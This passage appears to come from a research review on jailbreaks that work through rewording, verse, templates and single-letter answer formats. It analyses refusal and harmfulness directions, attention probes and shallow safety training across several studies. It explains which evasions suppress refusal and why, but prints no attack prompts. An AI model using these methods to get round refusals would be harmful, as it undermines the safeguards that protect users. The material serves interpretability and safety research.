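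Treating harmfulness as a single direction is also a simplification. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. Subtracting this category's own harmfulness direction changed the judgment to "No" on all requests from the category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed it on only 32% of them, and subtracting an average over all categories changed it on 52%. A low harmfulness projection may therefore mean only that the researcher used a direction from the wrong category.

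### How much harm the models still represent

The team then examined three classes of evasion, which are changes to a prompt that make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The three were machine-generated strings added to the request, persuasive rewording, and ready-made templates that surround the request with other text. The team averaged the score $s$ over all layers at the last token of the request and took an average above zero to mean that the model represented the request as harmful. The table gives the share of successful evasions that still met this criterion, and the same share for unaltered harmful requests that the models answered.

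| Model | Machine-generated strings | Persuasive rewording | Templates | Unaltered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

Most successes with machine-generated strings look like refusal failures, which fits Arditi and colleagues' result with such a string in Qwen 1.8B. Persuasive rewording is the class closest to verse, because it replaces the wording of the request instead of adding to it. It produced both kinds of failure. In Llama-2, more than half of the persuasive prompts that worked no longer counted as harmful. The claim that evasions weaken refusal but leave the representation of harm in place is therefore true of some classes and only partly true of rewording.

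The cut-off at zero is a convention, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best value may lie elsewhere. The score also works less well on unfamiliar prompts. On a collection of real chat messages, it flagged only about a third of the unsafe messages in Llama-3 and Qwen2. In Llama-2 it flagged 73% of the unsafe messages, but also 65% of the safe ones. The two perfect figures for Llama-2 in the table may therefore partly come from a tendency to count unusual prompts as harmful.

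Results on a third dataset show that the score's accuracy depends heavily on the examples used to compute the direction. In Qwen2, the score detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. After the team added a small number of examples from the same dataset to the harmful average, it detected between 83% and 95%. The model itself was unchanged, so its activations already contained enough information to identify most of the harmful texts, but the original averages did not capture it. Similarly, if a harmfulness direction computed from prose gives a low score on a poem, the cause may be poor measurement rather than the model's failure to recognise harm.

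### Do effective evasions lower represented harm?

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested a larger variety of evasions and came to a different conclusion. They applied 24 types to 352 harmful requests in a single model, Vicuna 13B. To compute a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT make each request harmless while keeping most of its words and its sentence structure, which gives a better-controlled comparison than using unrelated harmful and harmless prompts. At the end of the prompt, plain harmful requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with this direction, and the most effective types of evasion generally lowered it substantially. The preprint describes this as a fall in the model's perception of harm.

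Some types did not fit this pattern. Two that asked for the answer in a particular format often succeeded although the harmfulness reading stayed fairly high, as in a refusal failure. Two that distorted the spelling brought the cosine below zero but succeeded less than 20% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that the model may not have understood the distorted text. A model can therefore represent little harm when it simply does not understand the prompt, which Bisconti and colleagues also suspected in small models.

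The published version of the study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026; Rimsky now publishes as Panickssery), extended it to seven models and 26 types of evasion. Represented harm again fell in most of the models, but the size of the fall did not predict how well an evasion worked. In Qwen1.5 14B, one type of evasion, which assigned the model a persona, succeeded on 96% of requests although represented harm fell comparatively little. The two types with the largest falls across models succeeded on 64% and 30% of requests in Qwen.

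One of those two types, labelled "poems", keeps the harmful request in prose and places it among unrelated writing tasks, some of which ask for a poem about something harmless, so it does not test harmful requests written in verse. The other type also mixes the request with harmless tasks. Prompts of both types end with a harmless task, so a reading taken at the end may partly reflect that task. This could explain why these types had such large falls without being especially effective.

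Ball and colleagues also tested whether the fall helps cause evasions to succeed. For each type of evasion, they averaged the shift it produced in the activations, then subtracted this average from the activations of prompts in which other types had succeeded. In Vicuna 13B, this reduced the success rate on these prompts from 100% to an average of 2.3%, compared with 66.2% after subtracting a random vector of the same length. When they removed the harmfulness component from the shifts before subtracting them, the success rate fell only to 48.0%. The harmfulness component therefore accounted for about 46 of the 64 percentage points between the results for the original shifts and the random vector. In MPT 7B, it accounted for only 2 of 67.

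An Italian translation of the requests served as a control. It succeeded only 3.7% of the time in Vicuna 13B, and the shifts of effective evasions were much more similar to one another than to the translation's shift. This is further evidence that changing the language can leave refusal intact.

The token position at which activations were read probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. An example in the 2024 preprint counts the fixed tokens after the request as part of the end of the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues list the study among those that read activations at the last token before the answer. They say activations at that position mainly reflect refusal. If so, the fall in represented harm that Ball and colleagues measured may largely be a fall in refusal, which any successful evasion would show. The same doubt applies to the component that Ball and colleagues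 removed from the shifts.

In the published study, Ball and colleagues also computed a harmfulness direction from averages over all the tokens of each prompt, because Arditi and colleagues had linked the final tokens to refusal. Along this direction, represented harmfulness fell less in every jailbreak-prone model except MPT 7B, but the overall conclusion was the same. Some of the loss may therefore be real, particularly since Zhao and colleagues also found one when the evasion consisted of rewording. The two teams used different models and different harmless prompts, so only a study that tested the same evasions at both token positions could settle how much of each failure occurs.

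### A statement, a question and an affirmation

Two studies from 2026 use matched prompts, which makes it easier to identify what caused a change. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, started with image generators, which sometimes blocked a harmful message as a direct statement but produced it when it appeared as a question with a separate sign of agreement. Outsiders cannot inspect those systems, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in text with an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-VL-27B. They wrote 108 sets of matched prompts, each expressing a harmful claim as a direct statement, as a question, and as a question followed by an affirmation.

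The model refused 29.6% of the direct statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. A lower refusal rate for questions is reasonable because a question does not commit its author to a claim. But the rate for affirmed questions, which do commit the author, was only about halfway between the rates for questions and direct statements.

Simple measurements of location do not explain this. Xu and colleagues averaged the activations of each form over half of the sets and assigned each remaining prompt to the nearest average. This method correctly identified the form of at least 323 of the 324 prompts at every layer, starting with layer 1. A projection computed to separate refused from answered prompts first reached an AUC above 0.95 much later, at layer 31 of 64. The three forms were therefore separated long before their locations had a clear relation to refusal. Separate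 clusters of poems and prose might reflect only this early separation.

To find out which difference affects refusal, the researchers selected 13 cases in which the model refused the direct statement but answered both other forms. In all 13, its response to the affirmed question endorsed the original claim. They ran the affirmed question again and, at layer 52, replaced the activations of its last 21 tokens with those from the direct statement. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases.

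Replacing 21 activations so late in the network imports nearly everything the model had computed about the direct statement, so the return of refusal is not very surprising. A finer test is more informative. Let $P$, $Q$ and $A$ stand for the activations of the direct statement, the question and the affirmed question. The difference that remains after the affirmation is $m = P - A$. Xu and colleagues split it into a part that lies along the line between $P$ and $Q$ and a part perpendicular to that line:

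$$m^{\parallel} = (m \cdot v)\,v, \qquad m^{\perp} = m - m^{\parallel}, \qquad v = \frac{Q - P}{\lVert Q - P \rVert}.$$

Adding only $m^{\parallel}$, the part along the line, restored refusal in 11 cases. Adding the perpendicular part or random vectors restored none. When the team removed the component along the refusal direction from $m^{\parallel}$, the number of restored refusals fell from 11 to 1. So the effect came mostly from a loss of projection onto the refusal direction, which the affirmation had failed to reverse.

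In 105 further samples, turning the statement into a question lowered the refusal projection in 99, and the affirmation recovered 63% of the drop. An example shows how the model can still answer after a partial recovery. Suppose the model refuses when the projection is above 8, and the direct statement has a projection of 10 and the question one of 4. The affirmation recovers 63% of the 6 lost units, which raises the projection to about 7.8, just below the threshold. Adding the remaining 2.2 units to the question with the affirmation restores the refusal, but adding them to the plain question raises its projection only to 6.2. Likewise, in the experiment, adding $m^{\parallel}$ to the plain questions restored no refusals, but adding both $m^{\parallel}$ and the rest of the missing projection restored 11.

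The researchers averaged the full difference over the 13 cases and added this fixed correction to 15 new affirmed questions that the model had answered. The model then refused 11 of them, compared with at most 2 after a random correction. The correction also caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless prompts. The average of $m^{\parallel}$ restored only 2 refusals, so this part, which had worked well when computed for each case, did not generalise to new ones, perhaps because averaging had made it too short.

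The numbers are small and come from one model, and the 13 cases were selected because they showed the mismatch, so we can't use them to estimate how common it is. The study also measured only a refusal direction. The model endorsed the claims, which suggests that it processed their meaning correctly, but representing what a claim means is different from representing it as harmful. The results fit a refusal failure, but they also fit a model in which the question form lowered represented harm and the affirmation only partly raised it again.

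### Answering with a single letter

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the answer. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For an open-ended version, they removed the four options and reworded 830 of the questions to make sense without them. They gave both versions to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

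Llama refused in about 10% of its responses to open-ended questions, and Qwen in about 1%. In multiple-choice form, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They chose the correct option about as often on those questions as on the others. The refusals therefore depended on the form of the question and did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

At layer 11 of Llama, open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions scored about 0.04, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. Even the open-ended questions scored far below a set of plainly harmful prompts, which reached 0.34, possibly because Epifantsev and colleagues computed the refusal direction from a general safety dataset.

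The team then tracked the model's predicted answer across layers with a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 of Llama, while the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal stayed near zero throughout. In the open-ended format, that word became gradually more likely from about layer 11.

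If choosing a letter competes with refusing, then disabling the attention heads that promote the letters should let some refusals return. In Llama, disabling the ten most important of these heads lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal word's probability from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence of competition, because the refusal word was still unlikely. In Qwen, the refusal word did not return at all, and the differences in cosine were also small and noisy.

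The instruction to reply with only a letter, rather than the answer options themselves, prevented refusal. For 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the refusal word still had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt included the question and its four options. Adding the instruction lowered that probability to about 0.05. The instruction had this effect in three wordings and in either of two places in the prompt.

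Part of the result follows from how the researchers counted refusals. For multiple-choice questions, they looked only at the most likely next token and counted anything other than a letter as a refusal. But an instruction to write one letter makes every other first word less likely, including the first word of a refusal. For open-ended questions, they searched whole responses for phrases typical of refusals. A letter also reveals much less than an explanation, so a model could reasonably answer the multiple-choice version and refuse the open-ended one.

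The instruction does not change the question's hazardous content, so a failure to refuse seems a more natural explanation than a failure to recognise harm. But Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a harmfulness direction. In Llama, they also read the activations at the first fixed token after the request, between the two positions that Zhao and colleagues compared. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in cosine reflects harm and how much reflects refusal.

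### Both directions on verse

None of these studies measured both directions on verse. Zhao and colleagues measured both on other kinds of evasion. Their results for persuasive rewording suggest that verse could cause recognition failures for some requests and refusal failures for others in the same model. An average over many poems would hide this mixture, so a study has to record both projections and the model's response for each poem.

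The measurement would need harmful and harmless requests, each in prose and in verse. Without harmless poems, a researcher couldn't tell whether verse lowers the harmfulness projection only for harmful requests or shifts it by the same amount for every poem. The harmfulness direction would also have to separate harmful from harmless poems that weren't used to compute it, because a direction computed from prose alone may miss harm that the model does represent in poems. Measuring the projection at several tokens would be safer than measuring it at one, because the last token of a poem may be a rhyme word some distance from the part that makes the request harmful.

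A low harmfulness projection is evidence of a recognition failure, in the sense used here, only if the model's answer also supplies what the poem asked for. The model has then evidently worked out the request without representing its harm. If it instead replies vaguely about the poem's imagery, it may not have understood the request.

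## Verse and prose compared inside one model

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Icaro Lab's follow-up to the poetry study, compares harmful prose with harmful verse inside one model, Qwen3-14B. Sorokoletova and colleagues, who published it in May 2026, recorded attention weights rather than measuring either of these directions. Attention weights show how much each attention head draws on each token of the prompt. They differed so consistently between verse and prose that a probe could almost always distinguish the two, but they were much less useful for predicting which prompts would get an unsafe answer.

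In their January 2026 research agenda, Bisconti and colleagues had already predicted that poems and tales would produce substantially different attention patterns from plain requests with the same intent. This was a fairly safe prediction, because almost any two sets of texts with different lengths and vocabularies will produce different patterns. The difference matters for the map explanation only if it is related to refusal.

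### The prompts and the answers

The main dataset has 1,197 harmful prompts in prose and 1,200 verse versions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 125 of the prose prompts (10.44%) and 563 of the verse prompts (46.92%). This rise of 36 percentage points is close to the average rise in the original poetry study, which did not include Qwen3-14B.

The gap almost disappears in a smaller, hand-labelled calibration set, where the model gave unsafe answers to 6 of 20 prose prompts and 7 of 20 poems. If these prose prompts had the same 10.44% chance of an unsafe answer as those in the main dataset, six or more unsafe answers would occur in only about one in 70 samples of 20 prompts. So the calibration prompts were probably harder, or the human labellers applied a stricter standard than the language models that labelled the main dataset. The researchers used the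 calibration set to decide how to group the model's layers and to refine their labelling of tokens, so both choices rest on 40 prompts for which verse made hardly any difference.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also edited individual prompts and found that no single poetic device explained the effect and that changes in form were confounded with changes in vocabulary.

### From attention maps to 72 numbers

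Each time Qwen3-14B writes a token of its answer, every attention head assigns a weight to every token of the prompt. Across all layers, this produces about 32 million weights for a 99-token prompt and a 200-token answer. Sorokoletova and colleagues reduced these to 72 numbers per prompt.

They first kept only the largest attention weight among the heads at each position. They then divided the answer into three phases and the layers into four groups, and sorted the prompt's tokens into six types, partly using language models. Averaging the weights within each combination gives $3 \times 4 \times 6 = 72$ features. One feature is the average attention to punctuation in layers 5 and 6 early in the answer.

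| Token type | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Figurative | Metaphor and other non-literal language |
| Harmful payload | The part of the prompt that asks for something harmful |
| Setup | Remaining text, such as scene-setting |
| Technical | Specialist vocabulary |
| Function word | Articles, prepositions, pronouns and the like |
| Punctuation | Punctuation marks and line breaks |

The four layer groups differ greatly in size. With layers numbered from zero, the first group contains only layer 0, the second contains layers 1–4, the third contains layers 5–6 and the last contains layers 7–39. The last group averages over 33 of the 40 layers, including the middle ones, where other studies find most of the evidence about refusal. If verse changed attention by 0.11 in three of those layers and did not change it in the other 30, the group's feature would change by only 0.01.

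### What the probes could read

The researchers trained one probe to tell verse from prose and two to predict whether the answer would be unsafe, one using verse and the other using prose. These are the results for logistic regression, with the accuracy of always guessing the more common class for comparison.

| Prompts | Property | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy of constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
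| Prose and verse | Format | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
| Prose | Safe or unsafe answer | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.50 |
| Verse | Safe or unsafe answer | 0.658 | 0.722 | 0.53 |

The constant guess for prose scores only 0.50 because the researchers balanced the classes by leaving out most of the safe cases. They also kept the two versions of each prompt together in either the training or the test data, so the format probe could not benefit from having seen the same request in its other form. Two kinds of non-linear classifier did no better at predicting safety, which suggests that the 72 features contain little further information about it.

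Training the safety probes within each format was the right choice. Verse gets more unsafe answers, so in the combined data, a classifier given only a prompt's format would reach an AUC of about 0.72 for safety, which is as good as either of the real safety probes.

When the researchers projected the 72 features onto three dimensions, the poems formed a compact cluster, and the prose prompts spread over a much larger area that overlapped it. Safe and unsafe cases were mixed together. These features therefore don't show a region of verse where safeguards are absent, because 637 of the 1,200 poems got safe answers and lay in the same cluster as the 563 that didn't. But the original explanation concerns activations, and two prompts with similar attention features can have very different activations.

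Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model detects poetic form, so a failure to detect it does not explain the unsafe answers. They suggest that verse makes the model process the prompt in a distinct way that is largely independent of harm detection. The first conclusion depends on what information the format probe used.

### Length and line breaks

Some of the token types nearly define the format. Figurative language is common in the poems and rarer in the prose, and the punctuation type includes line breaks, which verse has by definition. The researchers assigned these labels independently of how the model processes the tokens. If a prose prompt contains no figurative tokens, the model cannot attend to any, and a probe can use that absence to identify prose.

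Length creates a similar problem. The verse prompts were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose ones, and each head's total attention is fixed. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over either a 30-token prose prompt or a 99-token poem, and gives none to the answer written so far. The punctuation token counts below are invented.

| | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt | 30 | 99 |
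| Punctuation marks and line breaks | 3 | 15 |
| Average attention to each | 1/30 ≈ 0.033 | 1/99 ≈ 0.010 |
| Total attention to all of them | 0.10 | 0.15 |

This head weights every token equally and detects nothing about the text, yet a probe could use either of the last two rows to distinguish verse from prose. Taking the largest weight across several such heads would not change this, because they all give the same value.

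The format probe's weights fit this account fairly well. Its strongest signs of prose were attention to punctuation and attention to function words, as we would expect if averages shrink in longer prompts. Attention to figurative language was a sign of verse, and attention to setup text in the same layers and phase was a sign of prose. These two signs could reflect how much figurative language and setup text the prompts contain. Length alone does not explain why the signs are concentrated in the first few layers, so real differences in attention probably also contribute.

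*PsychoPass* (2026) is an extreme example of how misleading length can be. In its 7,525 conversations, an automated adversary tried to get harmful answers from four models. Every failed attempt ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average. Any measurement that grows with conversation length therefore predicts the outcome almost perfectly, whatever else it measures.

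The follow-up to the poetry study does not appear to control for length. Each feature was standardised across prompts, but this preserves differences between long and short ones. None of the three probes predicts format from length alone, and the stated limitations do not mention length. A simple check would be to replace the real attention weights with uniform ones and retrain the format probe. If accuracy stayed near 0.985, the result would reflect the prompts rather than the model. Comparing poems with prose prompts of the same length would also help.

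Even with length controlled, the probe might be detecting DeepSeek-R1's way of writing poems rather than verse in general. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the verse from one set of instructions and a few example poems, which might also explain why the poems cluster so tightly. High accuracy on one dataset often does not carry over to another. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful prompts scored above 98% on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. To find out whether Qwen3-14B's attention distinguishes verse in general, researchers would have to test the probe on poems by people and by other models.

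### Why the safety probes did poorly

Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the safety probes did poorly because the computations that matter for safety happen elsewhere, for example in the MLPs. That is plausible, but the comparison with the format probe is uneven, because the format probe had 2,397 examples and the prose safety probe had only 244 in each balanced sample. The prose safety probe's accuracy also varied by about 0.09 between test runs. Averaging over 33 layers may also have removed information that individual heads contain. In Qwen 1.8B, for example, Arditi and colleagues traced the loss of refusal to eight heads, and an average over a whole network could easily miss a change in so few.

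Safety labels are also less reliable than format labels. Researchers know which prompts DeepSeek-R1 rewrote, but whether an answer counts as unsafe depends on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of counting successful jailbreaks in three open-weight models. For harmful requests in languages with little training data, searching the answers for typical refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while having a language model grade them for harmful content gave 2.7%.

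A single response is also an imperfect label for a prompt, because a model can refuse a request many times and then, by chance, answer it. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each unaltered request, the stricter method still gave a success rate of 50%.

However, noisy labels alone probably cannot explain an accuracy of 0.66. A probe that predicted the true outcome every time would score that low only if about a third of the labels were wrong. In the original poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues collected 2,100 human labels for 600 answers, and these agreed strongly with the labels from their three judge models. The label "safe" is a bigger concern, because it covers both refusals and vague replies about a poem's imagery. A probe has to put both in the same class, even though their attention patterns could be quite different.

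In the safety probes for both verse and prose, attention to the harmful part of the prompt was the most important predictor of whether the answer would be safe. This resembles the result in Qwen 1.8B, where the heads that contribute to refusal attended less to the harmful words. But the weights were small, and several other token types played different roles in the two formats. More attention to figurative or technical language predicted a safe answer in verse and an unsafe one in prose, so a safety probe trained on prose might fail on poems.

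Sorokoletova and colleagues did not measure harm detection, so these results do not establish that verse changes processing independently of it. Attention could show the same weak signal whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it but failed to refuse.

### Do attention weights explain behaviour?

Researchers have also long disputed whether attention weights explain what a model does. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the highest weights are responsible for the output. They mostly used bidirectional LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention mechanism combined the results just before the output.

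If attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, such as how much removing a word changes the output. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between attention and the effect of removing a word was 0.30. It was also below 0.5 in most of the other datasets.

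Their second test changed the attention weights. They argued that if different weights give the same prediction, we have no good reason to treat the original weights as the explanation. In one negative film review, the network attended heavily to the word "waste". The researchers found weights that favoured entirely different words, including "was", without changing the network's score. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the score by only 0.006.

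Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but disputed the second. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights separately for each text tests a model that training never produced. They also argued that attention can be one of several explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether attention mattered by fixing all the attention weights at the same value. This made almost no difference to performance on two sets of news texts, so they excluded those datasets from later tests. On a set of medical records about diabetes, performance fell from 0.775 to 0.706, where 1 is perfect. They also gave the original network's attention weights to a simpler model that looked at each word without its context. On IMDb reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights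 and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes avoiding the problem by using saliency methods, which directly estimate how much each input word affects the output. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged the dispute unlikely to end soon. Bisconti and colleagues knew of this dispute when they chose to study attention. Their agenda cites Jain and Wallace's warning that attention patterns can mislead, and adds that a single head may respond to several unrelated features.

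The 2019 results do not transfer directly to Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads across 40 layers. But attention is harder to interpret in a large model in at least one way, because by layer 20 the vector for a token already contains information from earlier tokens. Attention to a harmful word may therefore draw on earlier words in the sentence, and attention to a later comma may draw on the harmful word.

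An attention weight also leaves out what a head takes from a token. If the head gives token $j$ the weight $\alpha_j$ and takes from it the vector $u_j$, it adds

$$\alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2 + \alpha_3 u_3 + \cdots$$

to the residual stream. Suppose a head gives the key word of a request a weight of 0.5 in both prose and verse. If $u_j$ has a projection of 4 on the refusal direction in prose and 0.4 in verse, the head adds 2 to the refusal projection in the first case and 0.2 in the second. The 72 features would be identical.

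Both sides of the dispute would probably accept that the format and safety probes describe attention. They disagree about whether the different attention patterns caused the unsafe answers. Showing causation would require an intervention, such as making the heads attend to a poem's harmful part as strongly as they do in the prose version and checking whether the model then refuses.

### Did the poems ask for the same thing?

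The comparison also assumes that each poem contains the same request as its prose version. In the original study, Bisconti and colleagues checked whether each rewritten prompt stayed in the same category of harm. The benchmark has only 12 categories, and one covers all non-violent crimes, so a request about tax fraud could turn into one about shoplifting and still pass the check.

The two papers also describe the rewriting differently. According to Bisconti and colleagues, the instructions told DeepSeek-R1 not to add to the harmful content. The version that Sorokoletova and colleagues print tells the model to preserve the original intent but contains no such ban. It also specifies what kind of answer the poem should request, and the prose prompt may not have specified this. Some of the additional unsafe answers might therefore come from a change in the request. A poem could also be vaguer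 than the original and get a harmless reply, which would lower the number of unsafe answers.

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a paper from outside the lab, attributes to the original team the claim that its 20 hand-written poems are strictly equivalent in meaning to the prose. Sorokoletova and colleagues used a separate embedding model to map their prompts by topic, but prompts on the same topic can contain different requests. A stronger check would be to have readers who had not seen the prose state the request in each poem, then compare their statements with the original. Translation studies made a similar check by translating prompts back into English.

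### From attention to the residual stream

Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides brief peaks in attention and that keeping only the strongest head discards the others. They also acknowledge that they did not test how much the results depend on the choice of token types, and that they used only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off and answers of a fixed length. They expect the mechanism to be similar in other models, partly because poems work against many models and partly because of earlier evidence that networks converge on similar weights. But a mechanism common to all models would not explain why verse had such uneven effects in the original study.

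They also note that they examined only attention and did not follow its output through the MLPs and the residual stream. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) introduces a method for doing this with harmful prompts in general. In each layer, it measures how well a probe can detect harmfulness in the attention update and in the MLP update separately. It also measures how much each update changes the evidence for refusal in the residual stream, and whether that change is larger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

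A study that looks only at attention could miss a difference produced by the MLP. For example, a prompt might enter a layer with a refusal projection of 1, and attention might add 0.2, whether the prompt is in prose or verse. If the MLP then adds 3 for prose and 0.5 for verse, the projections leaving the layer are 4.2 and 1.7. The whole difference comes from the MLP, even if the attention weights also differ for reasons unrelated to refusal.

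No study yet seems to have tracked the residual stream on matched harmful prompts in prose and verse, or to have repeated the attention analysis on another model. The closest work on activations, *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), concerns framing more generally. It treats every prompt as the product of a goal and a framing, and tries to separate the two inside the model. The approach could apply to verse, provided the poem and the prose prompt have the same goal.

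The existing data would support a closer comparison. Only 125 prose prompts got unsafe answers, so at least 435 of the poems that got unsafe answers have a prose version that was answered safely. Researchers could compare these pairs with pairs in which both versions were answered safely. Both groups contain the same change of format, so any difference between them is more likely to concern safety. Xu and colleagues subtracted the average of each matched set before comparing the forms of a request, which removes much of the topic's influence. Doing the same with the residual stream would show whether the poems that got unsafe answers had lost more of their refusal projection than the poems that got safe ones.

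## Why safety training misses unfamiliar wording, and what work on activations can add

That comparison could show whether verse lowers the refusal projection, but not why a model's refusals depend on wording. The usual explanation, which Icaro Lab applied to poems, is that pretraining covers far more styles than safety training does. If the safety examples leave out a style, nothing in training ensures that the model refuses harmful requests written in it.

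### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named this problem mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach. They also proposed a second cause of safety failures, competing objectives, which can operate even when the wording is familiar. Training teaches a model to follow instructions and penalises it for refusing harmless ones. If a prompt combines a harmful request with a harmless-looking instruction, this training favours complying, while safety training favours refusing. The instruction to reply with a single letter, which removed nearly all refusals in the study by Epifantsev and colleagues, may be an example.

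Both causes could apply to verse. A harmful poem may be unlike anything in the safety data, and it may also invite a reply in verse, which the model has learned to give. We can't tell from either cause what happens inside the model, because a model whose safety training had no poems could fail to recognize the harm, or recognize it and still not refuse.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a hypothesis, which it refines by considering which domains of language a model's training covers. Outsiders can't easily check that coverage, because most developers do not publish their safety data. Gemma refuses reliably in German, for example, but this could be because refusal carried over from English or because Google included German examples.

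### Styles that models know from harmless requests

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tested much milder styling than verse. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven standard test sets and had GPT-4o separate the harmful topic from the style pattern around it. In a harmless example, "Create a list of soils for ferns" would become "soils for ferns". They gave both versions to 36 models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Of these models, 32 gave unsafe answers more often when the request included the style pattern. The increase was largest in the Mistral family, while some Gemma and Llama models showed little change or a decrease.

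A phrase like "soils for ferns" doesn't clearly ask for anything, so a model might respond with a harmless definition. Some of the difference may therefore come from removing the request along with the style. Xiao and colleagues found the effect again in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns, so the missing request is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

They also looked for the source of the effect in the OLMo models' public instruction data. Style patterns that led to unsafe answers shared more two-word sequences with this data than patterns that did not. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar styles are the problem. These styles were familiar, but presumably from harmless requests that the models had learned to answer, so the training data may have lacked refusals in those styles.

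To test this, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B on sets of 1,000 harmless instructions, some asking for lists and others for poems. Every version gave more unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The increase was largest when the harmful test requests used the style of the fine-tuning data, and smaller when the researchers mixed in instructions without that style. Moving the style pattern from the beginning of the instruction to the end made little difference.

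In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 instructions per style and compared several ways of preserving refusal, including adding 50 safety examples in the same style and limiting how far fine-tuning could change the first tokens of the answer. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests that asked for a poem.

| Model | No protection | Ordinary safety examples | Poem-style safety examples | First tokens protected |
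|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Fifty examples are only about 0.5% of the data. A model would probably need more than that to learn to recognise harm in a request for a poem, so the result suggests that the models already represented the harm and only had to connect it to refusal. But these requests were written in prose, and only the answer was meant to be a poem. A request written as a poem, perhaps in metaphor, may be harder to recognise as harmful, and training models to refuse it might take many more examples.

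The paper measures how much protection reduces answer quality by having GPT-4o compare answers to harmless requests in the same style. Llama's win rate rose by 16.6 points with the poem-style safety examples and by 16.8 points without protection, so the examples reduced the gain by only 0.2 points. Protecting the first tokens limited the gain to 12.2 points. The win rate would fall if a model began refusing many harmless requests, but it does not count those refusals separately.

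### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Protecting the first tokens works because safety training has much of its effect there. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared Gemma and Llama-2 models before and after safety training and found that the training changed the models' token probabilities much more at the start of an answer than later on.

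The way a model assigns probabilities makes this unsurprising. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times \cdots$$

If training lowers $p_1$ for a typical harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.0005, the whole answer becomes a thousand times less likely, even if every later probability stays the same. Training that only compares whole answers then puts little further pressure on the probabilities of later tokens.

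When safety training is shallow, wording can also affect refusal without hiding any harm. A model may nearly always open its refusals with "I'm sorry", but a prompt that asks for a couplet makes other opening words more likely, whether or not the request is harmful. Once the model has written one of those words, little in its training favours refusing. Nobody has shown that verse works this way, but the single-letter instruction suppressed the refusal word, which fits this explanation.

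More recent work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a version that introduces the training material in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers. Over the first 128 tokens, total suppression was about three times as strong with the staged version, averaged over three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, it was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with the standard one, so the gain extended beyond the opening. But the unsafe answers came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the measurement does not show whether deeper training carries over to unfamiliar wording.

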